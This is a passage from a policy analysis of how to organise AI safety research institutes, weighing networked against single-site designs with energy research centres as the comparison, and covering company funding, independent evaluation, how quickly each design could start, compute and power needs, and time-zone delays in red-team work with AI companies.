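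Linked national centres offer a different protection, because if the American centre stays silent, the British one can still publish. But the companies with the strongest models are mostly American, and the US government could press them to stop giving foreign institutes early access. National centres would be least independent when independence mattered most, unless their governments had a legal right to inspect models before release in their own countries.

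Companies can also gain influence by funding research or giving it free use of their models. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. Neither arrangement shows that a company has changed any result, but a laboratory that relies on a company for free use of its models has a reason to soften its criticism of them, wherever the laboratory is.

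The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and help fund independent testers. It argues that safety claims about AI "rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, since the British institute also tests models, but it is reasonable to worry about companies choosing their own testers. A clearinghouse would need an office and a register of testers, who could work anywhere.

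### How quickly each could start

A network avoids the years it takes to construct a building, which matters when AI companies release new models every few months, but it can still wait a long time for committees and budgets. The record of existing schemes is mixed. The UK announced the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025 and awarded its first grants the following February. RAISE, a virtual institute, started in November 2025. Seven months later it was still in its pilot phase and seeking advisory board members, with applications open until September, according to era.gv.at's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* leaves RAISE's further development to the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

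A physical institute can also start quickly if it rents. The bioenergy institute in Emeryville leased its laboratories within weeks, and AI safety researchers mostly need desks, secure rooms and a good internet connection. The UK put its institute inside an existing department and gave it unusual freedom to hire. The Centre for Future Generations praises this as "a startup within government" and contrasts it with the EU's AI Office, which it says has struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff. The difference comes from hiring rules, since both bodies are in capital cities and neither had to wait for a building.

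The computers would take the most time to set up. By the think tank's figures, 200,000 superchips would need about 470 megawatts of electricity, or 94 megawatts at each of five campuses. Few places in Europe have that much power to spare, and an operator may wait years for a grid connection. By then, the chips in the original plan would be several generations old. An institute that rented computing while it waited could begin research much sooner, although the think tank warns that renting from foreign companies would leave Europe dependent on them.

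### Where the comparison with energy research breaks down

The bioenergy centres had to move plants, sugary liquids and microbes between laboratories, and a bad batch could spoil another group's experiment. AI safety research involves very little wet laboratory work. Some projects on biological weapons need it, and the AI Biosecurity Lab may too, but most researchers exchange code, data and access to models. The reactor simulation hub and the Phenix software team are better comparisons than the bioenergy centres, and both managed with people at several sites.

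The reactor hub could check its software against measurements from working reactors. AI safety researchers often can't do anything comparable, because they want to know whether a method will control systems that don't exist yet, and tests on today's models answer only part of that question. When data can't settle a disagreement, teams have to argue it out, and long arguments go better in person. This reason for co-location applies to energy research only in its most speculative areas.

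AI safety research also differs in how quickly its subject changes. New neighbours at Jussieu took at least two years to publish together, and the bioenergy centres took about three to reach a steady output. If a safety team took as long to finish its first joint paper, companies would have replaced the model it studied several times by then. Researchers in this field publish faster, often online before journal review, so the delay may be shorter. But the research questions could still change before a new campus brought any benefits. People who already know each other therefore have a bigger advantage in AI safety than they would in plant science.

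Energy researchers could also grow their own poplar, whereas safety researchers need a company's permission to examine the strongest models, and much of their work goes back and forth with its engineers. Davies told The Star that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". London is eight hours ahead of San Francisco for most of the year, so a question the red team sends from London at noon reaches California at four in the morning. Five rounds of attack and repair could take a week, compared with two days for teams whose office hours coincide. For work before a release, being near the company may matter more than being near other safety researchers, though being too close could make the testers less independent.

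AI systems now write code, run experiments and draft results, so a small team can start more projects than a large one could a few years ago. If six people with AI agents do the work of twelve, the number of pairs who need to keep up with each other's work falls from 66 to 15, and it is easier to put everyone in one room. Agents can also keep records that people neglect, so a colleague at another site can see what changed overnight.

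The same tools could make distance matter more. Once AI agents do most of the agreed work, people spend a larger share of their time choosing problems and deciding whether to believe the answers, which seem to suffer most when colleagues are apart. A team that runs more experiments also has more results to discuss. The studies of neighbours at Jussieu and MIT counted papers by people who did nearly all the work themselves, so their estimates may be too high or too low for teams that work mainly with AI agents.
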